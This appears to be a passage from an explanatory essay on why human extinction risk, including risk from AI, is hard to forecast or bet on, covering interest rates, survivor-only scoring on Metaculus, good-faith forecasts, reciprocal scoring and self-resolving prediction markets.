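Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *ρ* measures how much less people value the future than the present. A higher risk of extinction increases *ρ*. The term *σ* measures how willing people are to move their spending from one year to another. If *σ* is 1 and both *ρ* and *g* are 1%, the real interest rate is 2%.

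Chow and colleagues consider two extreme outcomes of AI. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, people would expect to be much richer later and would have little reason to save. The formula gives a real rate of 31% in this case. If people expected AI to kill everyone, they would also have little reason to save, so rates would rise too. In an online version of the argument, they observed that 30- to 50-year real rates were low, and concluded that either AI this powerful is unlikely within 30 to 50 years or financial markets are badly wrong.

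For small risks, each percentage point of annual extinction risk adds about one point to the interest rate. Metaculus's 1% chance by 2100, spread evenly over the remaining 73 years, would add about 0.014 points, far too little to detect among ordinary movements in bond prices. A 50% chance within four years would add about 19 points, since lenders would need to double their money over that period to break even. Interest rates can therefore show that investors as a group do not share Colbourn's expectations, but not whether they put the risk by 2100 at 1% or 0.01%.

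A low real interest rate is also compatible with a higher risk of extinction over several decades than it might suggest. Suppose the 30-year real rate is 3%, and growth and impatience account for two points, as in the paper's example. If extinction risk accounted for the entire remaining point, the formula would imply about a 26% chance of extinction within 30 years. A 3% rate does not rule out a risk that high, but other things can explain the remaining point, so the 26% is not an estimate of the risk.

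Real rates did reach about that level in 2026. Halperin said in March that the US 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). It was around 3% in August (Robertson, *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026). The 10-year real rate was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026).

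The investors Robertson interviewed had a more ordinary explanation, which was heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar firms had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) blamed government deficits instead, because long-term yields hardly moved when AI investments lost value in early November. Neither explanation involves extinction, and even a much larger rise in rates would need careful interpretation.

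One difficulty is that extinction and extreme prosperity can affect asset prices in the same way. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) calls these outcomes "doom" and "bliss". An extra dollar is worth nothing if everyone is dead or if AI has ended all scarcity, so both possibilities make people less willing to pay for a bond today. In the paper's model, no set of asset prices can distinguish a belief in one from a belief in the other.

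Andrews and Farboodi also studied how US bond yields moved when AI companies released new models. The later version of their paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), covers 30 releases between November 2022 and December 2025. On average, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus users expected general AI to arrive sooner.

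This is the opposite of what the simple theory predicts if news of faster progress makes investors expect either doom or bliss. Taken literally, the model implies that the average release lowered investors' forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. If it was the chance that fell, and the changes lasted, 30 releases would have lowered the annual estimate by almost three points, so it must have been at least that high to begin with, which is hard to believe. The paper also discusses other explanations, including that good news about AI improves government finances and makes US bonds safer.

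Rapid growth could also lower interest rates. An abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. People in this model differ in wealth and income, so average growth does not determine how much each person wants to save. In an earlier model, from Maresca (2025), rates rise well before AGI arrives because households compete to accumulate wealth. Fear of extinction does not cause the change in interest rates in either model.

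The case for extinction risk is simpler, because Chow and colleagues find that a higher risk of death raises interest rates in every type of model they consider. But their evidence from actual markets is mainly about growth. They also note that uncertainty can lower rates, since people save more when they fear a bad year. The effects of fearing extinction and fearing poverty could therefore cancel out, leaving rates unchanged.

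The argument also assumes that people act on their fears. Caplan says he has never met anyone worried about AI who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years. Perhaps such people are insincere, but lenders also limit how much they can borrow, and someone who gives survival a 30% chance may not want to be in debt if they survive. They may also prefer to keep money for efforts to prevent the disaster. Fox adds that most people who don't save for retirement are careless and most who do are following old habits, so saving is a poor guide to anyone's view of the distant future. A few thousand frightened people with modest savings could not move the US bond market even if they all borrowed as much as they could.

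### Later opinions and smaller disasters

Another way to settle early is to bet on what people will believe later. Fox suggested this because people closer to an extreme event should know more about it. For example, a contract could pay one cent for each percentage point in the Metaculus forecast of extinction by 2100 on 1 January 2030. Traders would collect in three years, and somebody who expected the forecast to rise could make money by buying now.

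If forecasters in 2030 use their information well, traders should expect their forecast, on average, to equal the probability of extinction by 2100 given that humanity survives until 2030. Suppose a trader estimates a 2% chance of extinction before 2030 and, if humanity survives until then, a 10% chance between 2030 and 2100. The total risk is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10, or 11.8%. But the contract can pay only if people are alive in 2030, so the trader values it at 10 cents, ignoring interest. This price is 1.8 percentage points below the total risk because it leaves out the risk before 2030.

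An earlier settlement date would leave out less of the risk but give forecasters less time to learn. A contract that settled in 2099 would let them learn a great deal but leave out nearly all the risk.

A more basic problem is that the contract pays for predicting opinion. Traders who think forecasters in 2030 will be too complacent will make money by betting on that complacency. The same problem arises when researchers pay forecasters for matching one another. It is especially clear in Manifold's *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, which asks whether Yudkowsky would then admit that he was wrong. A trader can be certain that AI is safe and still bet against an admission, because the answer depends on Yudkowsky's character and how he interprets events.

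Fox also listed milestones that people could bet on, such as a debate in Congress about AI rapidly improving itself or a certain level of funding for safety research. These are easy to verify, but they mostly measure how much attention the subject gets. More funding could mean that the danger has grown, or that people are doing more to reduce it.

Bets on smaller disasters could be settled, because an exchange could still pay its customers after a pandemic that killed 10% of humanity. The price would still be somewhat distorted if the pandemic might also kill everyone. Insurers already price the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. In the discussion of Fox's post, one participant noted that bond prices imply a probability that a borrower will default, but that no one can calculate the chance of a nuclear war or a global pandemic from existing market prices. Contracts on those events could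 provide prices to estimate it from.

Another participant worried that large markets on disasters would reward people for causing them, just as gambling has led people to bribe or injure athletes. Others answered that the stock market already offers such rewards, since someone could bet against an oil company and then blow up its pipeline. The participant who had raised the concern agreed that nobody would destroy the world to win a bet, but was more worried about events that a small group could cause, such as the poisoning of a water supply.

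Even a perfectly accurate price for a smaller disaster leaves a large gap. If extinction can happen only through a catastrophe that first kills 10% of humanity, then

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction given catastrophe)

Suppose a market price implies a 5% chance of catastrophe. Someone who thinks one catastrophe in 50 would end in extinction would put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, while someone who thinks it is one in five would put it at 1%. Their estimates differ by a factor of ten even if they both accept the market price. If AI caused extinction suddenly, the smaller disaster may never happen as a separate event, so a low price for it would give little reassurance. In either case, somebody has to estimate the chance that a catastrophe kills everyone, and no bet can pay them for getting it right.

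## What is a good-faith forecast, and why would anyone give one?

A good-faith forecast states what the forecaster believes after careful thought, even though no reward depends on whether it is right. Bets can't pay people for accurately estimating the chance of extinction, but a website or researcher can still ask for estimates and hope people answer in good faith. In the text of its question on extinction by 2100, Metaculus asks users to predict in good faith.

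A good-faith forecast states a sincere belief that the forecaster has considered carefully. Someone who enters 0.1% to collect points isn't stating a belief, and someone who truthfully enters the first number that comes to mind has hardly considered theirs. A forecaster can think hard, answer honestly and still be badly wrong because they have a distorted view of the risk.

### Scores that only survivors receive

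On an ordinary question, a forecaster who believes the chance of an event is *x* and reports *q* has an expected log score of

*x* ln(*q*) + (1 − *x*) ln(1 − *q*)

This is highest when *q* equals *x*, which is why the rule is proper. If the event is extinction, nobody will be there to award the first part of the score. What remains is

(1 − *x*) ln(1 − *q*)

This expression rises as *q* falls, whatever the value of *x*, so the best report is zero. On Metaculus, which accepts nothing below 0.1%, the best report is 0.1%.

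The table shows how many points a forecaster loses by answering honestly under the Metaculus Baseline score if humanity survives. A forecaster who enters 0.1% earns 99.9 points.

| True belief in extinction | Baseline score for an honest forecast | Points lost by not entering 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +98.6 | 1.3 |
| 5% | +92.6 | 7.3 |
| 20% | +67.8 | 32.0 |
| 60% | −32.2 | 132.0 |

Honesty costs almost nothing for people who consider extinction very unlikely, and a great deal for those who are most worried.

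Changing the scoring formula would not solve this problem. Suppose a platform awards a score *S*(*q*) for a forecast of *q* after the deadline if humanity survives. A forecaster who puts the chance of extinction at *x* expects (1 − *x*) × *S*(*q*), and the same *q* maximizes this whether *x* is 1% or 90%. To get different answers from these forecasters, the platform would have to pay something before the outcome is known, as Caplan did in his bets, or reward something other than the outcome, such as agreement with other forecasters.

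The same problem can arise in a company. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, imagines a manager who asks for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter. A forecaster who expects to be paid only if the firm survives the quarter has an incentive to answer zero, regardless of the true risk.

Scoring can encourage honest forecasts even when it is unlikely to happen. In Lehmann's example, forecasters predict whether the results of ten scientific studies would hold up if repeated, but there is money to repeat only one, chosen at random. They should still answer honestly, because the chance of receiving a score is the same whether a result holds up or not. With extinction, forecasters can receive a score only if it doesn't happen. This violates *state-independence*, the condition that a reward must be worth the same to the forecaster whichever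 outcome occurs. According to *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), even the scoring rules that need the fewest assumptions depend on this condition.

More generally, suppose a score after the event is worth *v* times as much to the forecaster as a score without it. Under the Brier score, the best report is then

*q* = *xv* / (*xv* + 1 − *x*)

This is also the formula for the price of a contract on nuclear war when money loses part of its value. If *v* is zero, the report is zero.

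The multiplier can also be greater than one. If a question asks whether something will happen before a deadline, forecasters can be scored early if it happens, but otherwise must wait until the deadline. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that this gives impatient forecasters an incentive to exaggerate the chance of Yes. They looked for this effect in the records of 202 Metaculus users, comparing events that have a fixed date, such as elections, with events that could happen at any time, such as the French president dissolving the National Assembly. For events that happened 30% of the time, their model gives an average forecast of 32.9% when the date was fixed and 36.4% when it was open.

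Hoga and Lehmann doubt that a habit of expecting dramatic things to happen soon explains this gap alone, because they found the reverse pattern in a small set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen. If they are right, Metaculus users shade their answers to earn points that have no cash value, though only moderately. Hoga and Lehmann suspect that users balance the reward against a wish to be honest, and that some do not know how the scoring works.

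The two distortions could affect the same person. A catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity in 2030 would probably leave Metaculus running, so an impatient forecaster has a reason to overstate its chance. That forecaster also has a reason to understate the chance of extinction. If they did both, dividing their extinction forecast by their catastrophe forecast would give a lower chance of a catastrophe ending in extinction than they believe.

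### Adding a motive for honesty

These calculations treat the forecaster as someone who wants only points. The following illustration adds a wish to be accurate for its own sake. Let *w* be the value of the points and *a* the value the forecaster places on accuracy, both with a squared penalty. The points matter only if humanity survives, while the wish for accuracy applies now, when the forecaster enters a number. The forecaster then minimises

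*w*(1 − *x*)*q*² + *a*(*q* − *x*)²

and the best report is

*q* = *ax* / (*a* + (1 − *x*)*w*)

A forecaster who believes the probability is 5% will report about 2.6% if points and accuracy matter equally to them. If points matter ten times as much as accuracy, the report falls to about 0.5%. If points matter one ten-thousandth as much, the report is 4.9995%, which is honest for any practical purpose. Nobody has measured *a* or *w* for people who forecast extinction, but the argument about whether to trust their answers is largely about how big *w* is compared with *a*.

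### Does anyone play for the points?

Users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in how to do the most good, have argued about this several times. One quoted a comment from the Metaculus page on extinction by 2100, which advised entering the lowest possible probability because the forecaster would earn the most points if humanity survived, and nobody would care if it did not. The commenter called the advice "pseudo humorous".

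The forum user who quoted it thought that a number of forecasters took such comments seriously, or were flippant about these questions for other reasons. The user advised readers to be extra careful before deferring to Metaculus on long-term risks, but also considered the counterargument that Metaculus's errors are visible because it publishes its numbers, while other sources may have larger errors that nobody can see.

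Another participant replied that points awarded in 2100 are worth almost nothing to anyone now, so even a slight concern for accuracy should outweigh them. Someone then guessed a 6% chance that Metaculus would exist in 2100, a 1% chance that a given user would be alive, and a 15% chance that a living user would still care, which gives a combined chance of about one in ten thousand. Another user thought survival to 2100 was somewhat more likely than that. But even if the combined chance were one in a hundred, a forecaster in the illustration above who believed 5% would report 4.95%.

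This is a strong reply if the points are the only attraction, but they may not be. In a separate discussion, an active Metaculus user said that people had joked about betting low on the existential questions, and hoped they were only joking. Another active user thought several were serious, because they cared more about feeling "smart" for gaming the system. That satisfaction is immediate, so it isn't reduced by the distance to 2100 or the uncertain future of Metaculus.

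The participant who dismissed points in 2100 was more worried about questions with nearer deadlines, where the strategy could make sense. They suggested treating it as a violation of a shared norm, at least on questions whose answers have social value, so that people who chose points over accuracy would feel bad about defecting from a common project. But they were unsure whether to discuss the problem in public, because a warning could teach the trick to people who had not thought of it, or persuade honest forecasters that everyone else was already cheating.

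If everybody on Metaculus had followed the advice to enter the minimum, the median forecast would be 0.1%. In November 2025 it was 1%, so roughly half of the forecasters, with recent answers weighted more heavily, had entered at least ten times the minimum. This does not show that they care much about the truth, because someone who believes 1% loses only 1.3 points by answering honestly. An entry of 0.1% does not prove that somebody is gaming the question either, because a person who sincerely thinks the risk is that low or lower would enter the same number.

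### Two minutes or two days

A forecaster can enter an honest answer in a moment, but researching the question well can take days. In Lehmann's model, a person can get better information with some effort, but no reward depends on the quality of the answer. Someone who cares only about rewards should then not make even a small effort, and a sincere forecaster might reasonably stop after two minutes.

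When points are worth almost nothing, even a faint wish to be right is enough to make a forecaster answer honestly, but it may not be enough to make them spend an afternoon on research. Suppose that careful study would move a forecaster from 5% to a better-founded 1%. Under a squared penalty, this would lower their expected penalty by (0.05 − 0.01)², or 0.0016. Even if they would pay $1,000 to avoid a penalty of 1, the study is worth only $1.60 to them. The incentive is similarly small for other rare events. When the forecasting company Good Judgment asked for the probability of nuclear war within a year, a forum participant noted that the short deadline helped, but that the Brier score still gave very weak incentives.

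Volunteers' accounts suggest that forecasters do stop making an effort. A biology expert who took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament wrote afterwards that they had gone with everyone else's predictions on the AI questions because they had little to contribute. That may have been sensible, but it added no information. Another person, who signed up for what seems to have been the same tournament, put a lot of thought into the first round but lost interest when nobody in the group started a discussion. They also recalled finding it tedious to reword the same general scepticism for one slightly different question after another.

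Extinction forecasters also get poor feedback. People who forecast elections learn within months whether they were too confident and can adjust, but anyone alive to check an extinction question will see the answer No. If Metaculus ran a new extinction question every year, the lowest forecast would get the best score every time, whether the true annual risk was one in a million or one in fifty. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) warns that users may treat a flawed reward scheme as feedback on their forecasts. After years of good scores, an honest forecaster could therefore come to believe that very low numbers are correct.

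### Why people answer anyway

Some people forecast extinction even when they can't be scored. One Metaculus question asks when the last human will die if an AI catastrophe causes extinction before 2300. Nobody can receive a score on it, because there will be no date to score against unless the extinction happens, and then no forecasters will be left. By October 2025, 71 people had answered, and their median date was February 2046.

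People probably give good-faith forecasts partly out of curiosity. Choosing a number forces them to decide what they think, and many enjoy that. Metaculus presents forecasting as interesting and fun, and describes its community as often "inspired by altruistic causes". Someone who expects governments or charities to use the forecast has a reason to answer truthfully, because a false number could lead to a bad decision. People also strongly prefer both to be honest and to appear honest, according to earlier research that Hoga and Lehmann cite.

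Wanting to appear honest or clever can make a forecast less accurate when no outcome will ever settle the question. A forecaster who predicts a financial crisis may become famous if it comes, and Hoga and Lehmann note that this kind of attention favours people who always predict calamity. Nobody will become famous for correctly predicting extinction, so any reputation gained from such a forecast depends on who hears it today. An estimate of 20% may sound hysterical to one group of colleagues and complacent to another.

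Fear of looking foolish can therefore move people's forecasts towards a number that already seems respectable. Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens, so that the earliest answers do not bias later ones. The 2100 question opened in 2017, so newcomers can now see the community's 1% before they forecast, unless they change a setting to hide it. Someone who first thought 10% may treat the crowd's figure as real evidence and lower their answer, which is a good-faith response. Or they may still believe 10% but report 2% to avoid standing out.

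Advocates have another reason to misreport. A campaigner who believes the risk is 5% might say 20% to get attention, much as Colbourn bet partly for publicity, and somebody who fears panic or heavy regulation might say 0.1%. Group loyalty is harder to classify. A reader of one commentary on the tournament suggested that specialists in existential risk gave high estimates either because people who expect a catastrophe choose that career or because their income depends on the danger. In the first case, the specialists are sincere but unrepresentative. In the second, they might be exaggerating, or they might have come to believe what suits them. Asking for good faith can discourage deliberate exaggeration, but it can't correct an honestly held belief.

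### How platforms word and score these questions

Metaculus asks for good-faith forecasts on its 2100 question but still scores them in the ordinary way. Scoring this question is hard to reconcile with Metaculus's own rules, which require a yes-or-no question to have a clear way to resolve as either answer. A question about whether any prediction market would cause its users to lose at least $1 million before 2023 failed this test, because a single news report could have established a Yes but a No would have required an enormous investigation.

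Metaculus resolved that question as Ambiguous because it did not introduce annulment until April 2023. Its policy is now to annul such questions, even when a qualifying event is discovered. Otherwise, experienced users would notice that forecasts are scored only if the answer is Yes, and they would raise their forecasts on every similar question. The extinction question has the opposite bias, since its forecasts can be scored only if the answer is No.

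Metaculus corrects a related distortion by averaging scores over a question's whole planned lifetime. Its example is a question on whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. Without the correction, users could forecast nearly 100% at the start, when only a Yes could end the question, and lower their forecasts later. Metaculus therefore gives every day between an early Yes and the planned closing date a score of zero. This works because someone is still there to calculate the average after the landing.

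Another platform, Good Judgment Open, accepted forecasts on *Will climate change be a cause of human extinction by 2100?* (2022) from July to October 2022. It told forecasters that it would not score their answers but might evaluate them in later years. Climate change would count as a cause if extinction could not have happened without it, even if other things contributed. An administrator later voided the question.

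In the illustration, this arrangement sets *w* to zero, so anyone who cares about accuracy at all, including people who expect 60%, does best by reporting exactly *x*. The arrangement also removes one of the few rewards for doing research. Hoga and Lehmann consider "no rewards" as a remedy for the distortions they study. They find it undesirable, because rewards encourage accuracy, and difficult, because forecasters will still care about their reputations.

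### Questions that assume survival

The incentive problem disappears if a question is only about worlds in which people survive. Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of 33 questions about life after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The series runs from July 2024 to January 2036, and its questions assume that AGI does not cause extinction unless otherwise stated.

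Let *p* be the probability that some event happens if humanity survives. A forecaster who reports *q* has an expected log score of

(1 − *x*) × [*p* ln(*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)]

The chance of survival multiplies both parts equally, so the best report is *p*. Someone who expects extinction and someone who considers it impossible both have a reason to say honestly what they expect the world to be like if humanity survives.

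In October 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus for five years after AGI were 8.79 billion biological humans (41 forecasters) and 7.4% annual growth in the world economy (35 forecasters). Neither figure indicates the chance of survival. In *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, a post announcing the series, a member of the Metaculus team put their probability of doom at around 60% and said that a future without extinction was still worth planning for. If all of that 60% were extinction, this person could accept the 8.79 billion forecast and still expect an average of only 3.5 billion people across all possible futures.

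The series makes an exception for extinction itself, and *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) asks for the probability directly. The forecast was 2% from 142 people in October 2025 and 1% from 168 a year later. The question closes on 1 January 2036, when most of its forecasters will probably be alive and Metaculus may well still exist, so the reply that points will be worthless in 2100 is much weaker here. If humans survive, a forecaster who believed 60% and honestly entered it would get a Baseline score of −32 in 2036, while one who entered 0.1% would get nearly 100.

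The post recommends deferring to the community prediction on short-term questions about subjects like geopolitics. For some long-term questions, it recommends examining the forecasters' reasoning before giving their numbers much weight, and it includes a request for forecasters to explain that reasoning in comments. In October 2025, the extinction question had 142 forecasters and 11 comments, so most forecasters had not explained their numbers in writing.

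## Can forecasters be paid without waiting for the answer?

Researchers can pay forecasters within days if the reward depends on other people's forecasts instead of on what eventually happens. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% can then collect as easily as someone who puts it at 0.1%, because neither has to wait to see whether humanity survives. But this means paying people to predict opinion, so researchers need some reason to believe that opinion will follow the evidence.

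The simplest scheme pays two people when their answers match. Von Ahn and Dabbish used it in 2004 for an online game in which two strangers labelled the same picture and scored if they chose the same word. Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 ways of rewarding answers that nobody can check, points out that this scheme gives players no reason to share knowledge they don't expect the other to have. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species.

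### Two teams predicting each other

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed choosing the other players more carefully. An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and splits them into two teams that have no contact with each other. Everyone forecasts the same quantity. The organiser then pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median, with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance.

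Suppose the question is the chance of extinction by 2100, and the median forecasts are 1% for team A and 3% for team B. A member of team A who said 2% missed team B's median by one point. A teammate who said 5% missed it by two points and gets four times the penalty. Both can be scored without waiting until 2100. Each forecaster should reason that the other team's members are good forecasters who will study the question, so the best way to predict their answer is to study it too.

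The forecasters could also settle on an answer that takes little effort. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick internet search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of them wins a large prize if they all give the same answer, and nobody wins anything otherwise. If Anna expects the others to say zero, she should say zero too, since any other answer forfeits the prize. The same reasoning applies to the other two answers, so all three are equilibria, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their answer while the others keep theirs. The organiser can't just reward 500 million, because they don't know which number careful work would produce.

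Now suppose Anna is a "good-faith forecaster" who always does the modelling, and Bob and Charlie know that the group contains one. Answers of zero or 100 million can no longer win, because Anna won't give either. Bob and Charlie can get the prize only by doing the modelling themselves and arriving at 500 million. They don't need to know that the good-faith forecaster is Anna. This works only if the prize is large enough to justify the work and everyone expects careful people to reach the same answer.

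Karger and colleagues conclude that the careful answer is then the only equilibrium. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because if Bob expects Charlie to be lazy, the prize is already lost and Bob has no reason to work either. A bigger problem is that the argument assumes a prize that is won only if everyone's answers match, whereas Karger and colleagues recommend paying for closeness to a median, which one person rarely moves. If 24 of the 25 people on each team say zero and the last one says 500 million, both medians are zero and the lazy forecasters receive the full payment. To rule this out, about half of each team would have to be like Anna, or everybody would have to care at least a little about the truth.

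### What a prize can buy

The formal model takes the second route and assumes that everybody cares a little. Each forecaster's satisfaction is

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here θ is the true value, f is the forecaster's report, and f̄ is the average of everyone's reports. The weight α measures how much the forecaster cares about the truth for its own sake, π is the size of the prize, and C(e) is the cost of effort e. Each forecaster gets a private estimate θᵢ that is correct on average and has variance 1/e, so doubling the effort halves the variance.

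After seeing θᵢ, the forecaster does best by reporting

f = (α E[θ | θᵢ] + π E[f̄ | θᵢ]) / (α + π)

where E[θ | θᵢ] is the forecaster's best guess of the truth, and E[f̄ | θᵢ] is their best guess of the average report. (The paper leaves out the division by α + π, without which the weights would not add up to one.) The report is a weighted average of what the forecaster believes and what they expect others to say. If everyone else is honest, these are the same number, because other people's estimates are scattered around the truth and θᵢ is the forecaster's best guess of where the truth is. So the forecaster reports θᵢ.

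The prize also gives people a much stronger reason to do research than a request for good faith does. When everyone is honest, a forecaster who puts in effort e has an expected penalty of (α + π)/e, where π is the prize. If each unit of effort reduces satisfaction by one unit, the best amount of effort is the square root of α + π. When α is 1, adding a prize of 99 raises the best amount of effort from 1 to 10, which cuts the forecaster's typical error by about two-thirds.

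However, the prize gives no help in choosing between the truth and some other number that everyone might agree on. Suppose all the other forecasters add ten points to their honest estimates. Someone who cares only about the prize should add ten points too, so exaggeration is as stable as honesty. Someone who also cares about the truth would add a little less:

10 × π / (α + π)

With α equal to 1 and π equal to 99, this comes to 9.9 points. If all the forecasters work this out, they will expect each other to add 9.9, so each will add 9.8, and so on down to zero. In theory, then, even a slight concern for the truth leads everyone to report honestly. But removing half the exaggeration would take about 69 rounds of this reasoning, and real people may stop after one or two. A smaller prize would reduce the number of rounds needed, but it would also give forecasters less reason to do research.

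### An experiment on questions with answers

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested whether reciprocal scoring makes forecasts less accurate than ordinary scoring. They recruited 1,479 paid survey participants through the website Prolific and kept 1,284 after removing those who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers. Each person forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID cases in India.

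The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. In the Brier group, the five people whose forecasts came closest to the actual outcomes won $100 each. In the reciprocal group, the prizes went to the five who came closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The unscored group had five prizes too, but a lottery decided who won them. Another 17 people, all superforecasters, answered the same questions.

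The main measure was the squared distance between a person's middle estimate and the outcome. A second measure also used the rest of the range each person gave, from their 5th to their 95th percentile. Both measures are scaled so that the unscored group averages zero, and lower scores are better.

| Group | People | Median error, middle estimate | Median error, full range | Median minutes spent |
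|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the main measure, the reciprocal and Brier groups were practically tied (p = 0.40), and both beat the unscored group. On the full range, the Brier group did better than the reciprocal group (p = 0.03), which still beat the unscored group. The benefit of scoring was fairly small. The reciprocal group clearly beat the unscored group on only two or three questions out of ten.

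The experiment is weaker evidence about forecasts of extinction. Lehmann points out that the participants were ordinary people predicting experts, rather than two equal teams predicting each other. They may have assumed that the experts would be close to the truth, in which case the obvious strategy was to look for the true answer and ignore the experts.

The individual answers fit this explanation. One question asked how many earthquakes of at least magnitude 1.5 there would be worldwide on 30 June. The median estimate was 130 in the Brier group, who were paid to predict the earthquakes, and 133 in the reciprocal group, who were paid to predict the superforecasters. The superforecasters' own median was 180. Two teams of specialists who know each other's opinions on extinction might behave quite differently.

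Research could also help with these questions. The organisers linked to past data for each one, and the answers arrived within four weeks. Human extinction has no past cases to study. If an expert panel were badly wrong about the risk, people who matched it would still collect their prizes, and nobody would discover the mistake.

### Shared errors and private knowledge

A second study used reciprocal scoring in its intended form, with two teams of about a dozen forecasters who had excelled in earlier tournaments. In August 2020, they estimated how many Americans would die of COVID and how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change the total. The teams had no contact but ranked the policies similarly (the rank correlation was 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Yet the forecasters underestimated deaths in both years. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual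 number was almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

Some of the policy rankings agreed with later research, such as the low ranking of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, but others did not. The two teams' combined answers ranked a three-week stay-at-home order above any other single policy. Several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked, although many of the real orders were less strict. Agreement between the teams was therefore a poor guide to whether they were right.

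A forecaster who notices that everyone else shares an error has a reason to go along with it. Suppose someone believes the chance of extinction is 20%, expects the other team's median to be 1%, and gives the prize nine times as much weight as the truth. By the formula, their best report is (20 + 9 × 1)/10, or 2.9%.

Karger and colleagues reply that nobody should expect a biased answer from forecasters with excellent records. Superforecasters have proved well calibrated on elections, economic output and pandemics, meaning that events they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. Their reply is persuasive for similar questions, but no one has a record on extinction, and a forecaster can respect the other team's judgement about elections while thinking that team complacent about AI.

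After the COVID exercise, the organisers asked the forecasters anonymously whether they had been honest. Of the 19 who completed the survey, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, and estimated the average difference at about 15%. This is somewhat reassuring, but the forecasters may have been less likely to expect a biased answer about COVID deaths than they would be about extinction.

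Private knowledge creates the same temptation as in the Iberian lynx case. A forecaster who reads an important article available only in an uncommon language might ignore it because the other team won't have seen it. The proposed remedy is to use large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%.

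That figure depends heavily on the numbers chosen. The chance that everyone misses the article is 28% with a dozen people, as in the COVID exercise, and 61% with 50 people who each have a 1% chance of finding it. The person who finds it must also persuade enough teammates to move the median.

Two friends on opposite teams could also agree on a number and skip the research. To prevent this, Karger and colleagues suggest keeping the teams anonymous, monitoring how people reason, and scoring forecasters against several teams or against a randomly chosen person. They would discourage laziness by requiring regular contributions to team discussions and giving separate prizes for good explanations.

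These measures might catch a deal between friends, but forecasters can also coordinate without speaking. Metaculus's public median for extinction by 2100 was 1% in both March 2021 and November 2025, so two teams that want to match each other could both report 1%.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that these scores are only a "silver standard" compared with scores based on outcomes. They would trust them only where they demonstrably reduce random variation or bias, or help to predict checkable outcomes. They also suggest asking every long-run question twice, once for the forecaster's own estimate and once for a prediction of the other team's median. A forecaster who believes the risk is 20% but expects the other team's median to be 1% can then report both numbers and still earn money for the second. On an ordinary long-run question,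 the forecaster's own estimate can eventually be scored against the outcome too, but on extinction it can't, so that estimate again relies on good faith and only the prediction of the median earns money. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring later that year.

### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replaced the two teams with a queue. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and give their own. After each forecast, a random draw decides whether the market ends. When it does, the last forecast takes the place of the real outcome. The final few people receive a flat fee, and everybody before them gets a payment based on how far they moved the forecast towards the last one:

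payment = *r* ln(*q* / *q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*₀))

In this formula, *q*₀ is the forecast a person found, *q* is the one they left, and *r* is the final forecast. Suppose someone finds a 10% chance of extinction and lowers it to 5%. If the final forecast is 4%, they gain 0.024 units of money. If it is 12%, they lose 0.036. Anyone who repeats the previous forecast gets nothing.

The organisers can also run this as a market in shares. A Yes share then pays the last price instead of one dollar, so somebody who bought at 5 cents receives 12 cents if the market ends at 12%. A person who thinks the extinction risk is higher than the price suggests can therefore profit even if no extinction happens.

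The last forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts and should be better informed than any of them, so the organisers use that forecast as a substitute for the truth. This gives earlier forecasters a reason to exaggerate. Someone who lowers the forecast from 10% to 5% gains 0.017 if the last forecast is also 5%, but someone who lowers it to 1% gains 0.071 if the last forecast is also 1%. A forecaster who believes 5% might therefore say 1% and hope that the last person believes it. This works less well when many people with their own evidence forecast in between. The organisers pay the final *k* people a flat fee because too few forecasters follow them to discourage exaggeration.

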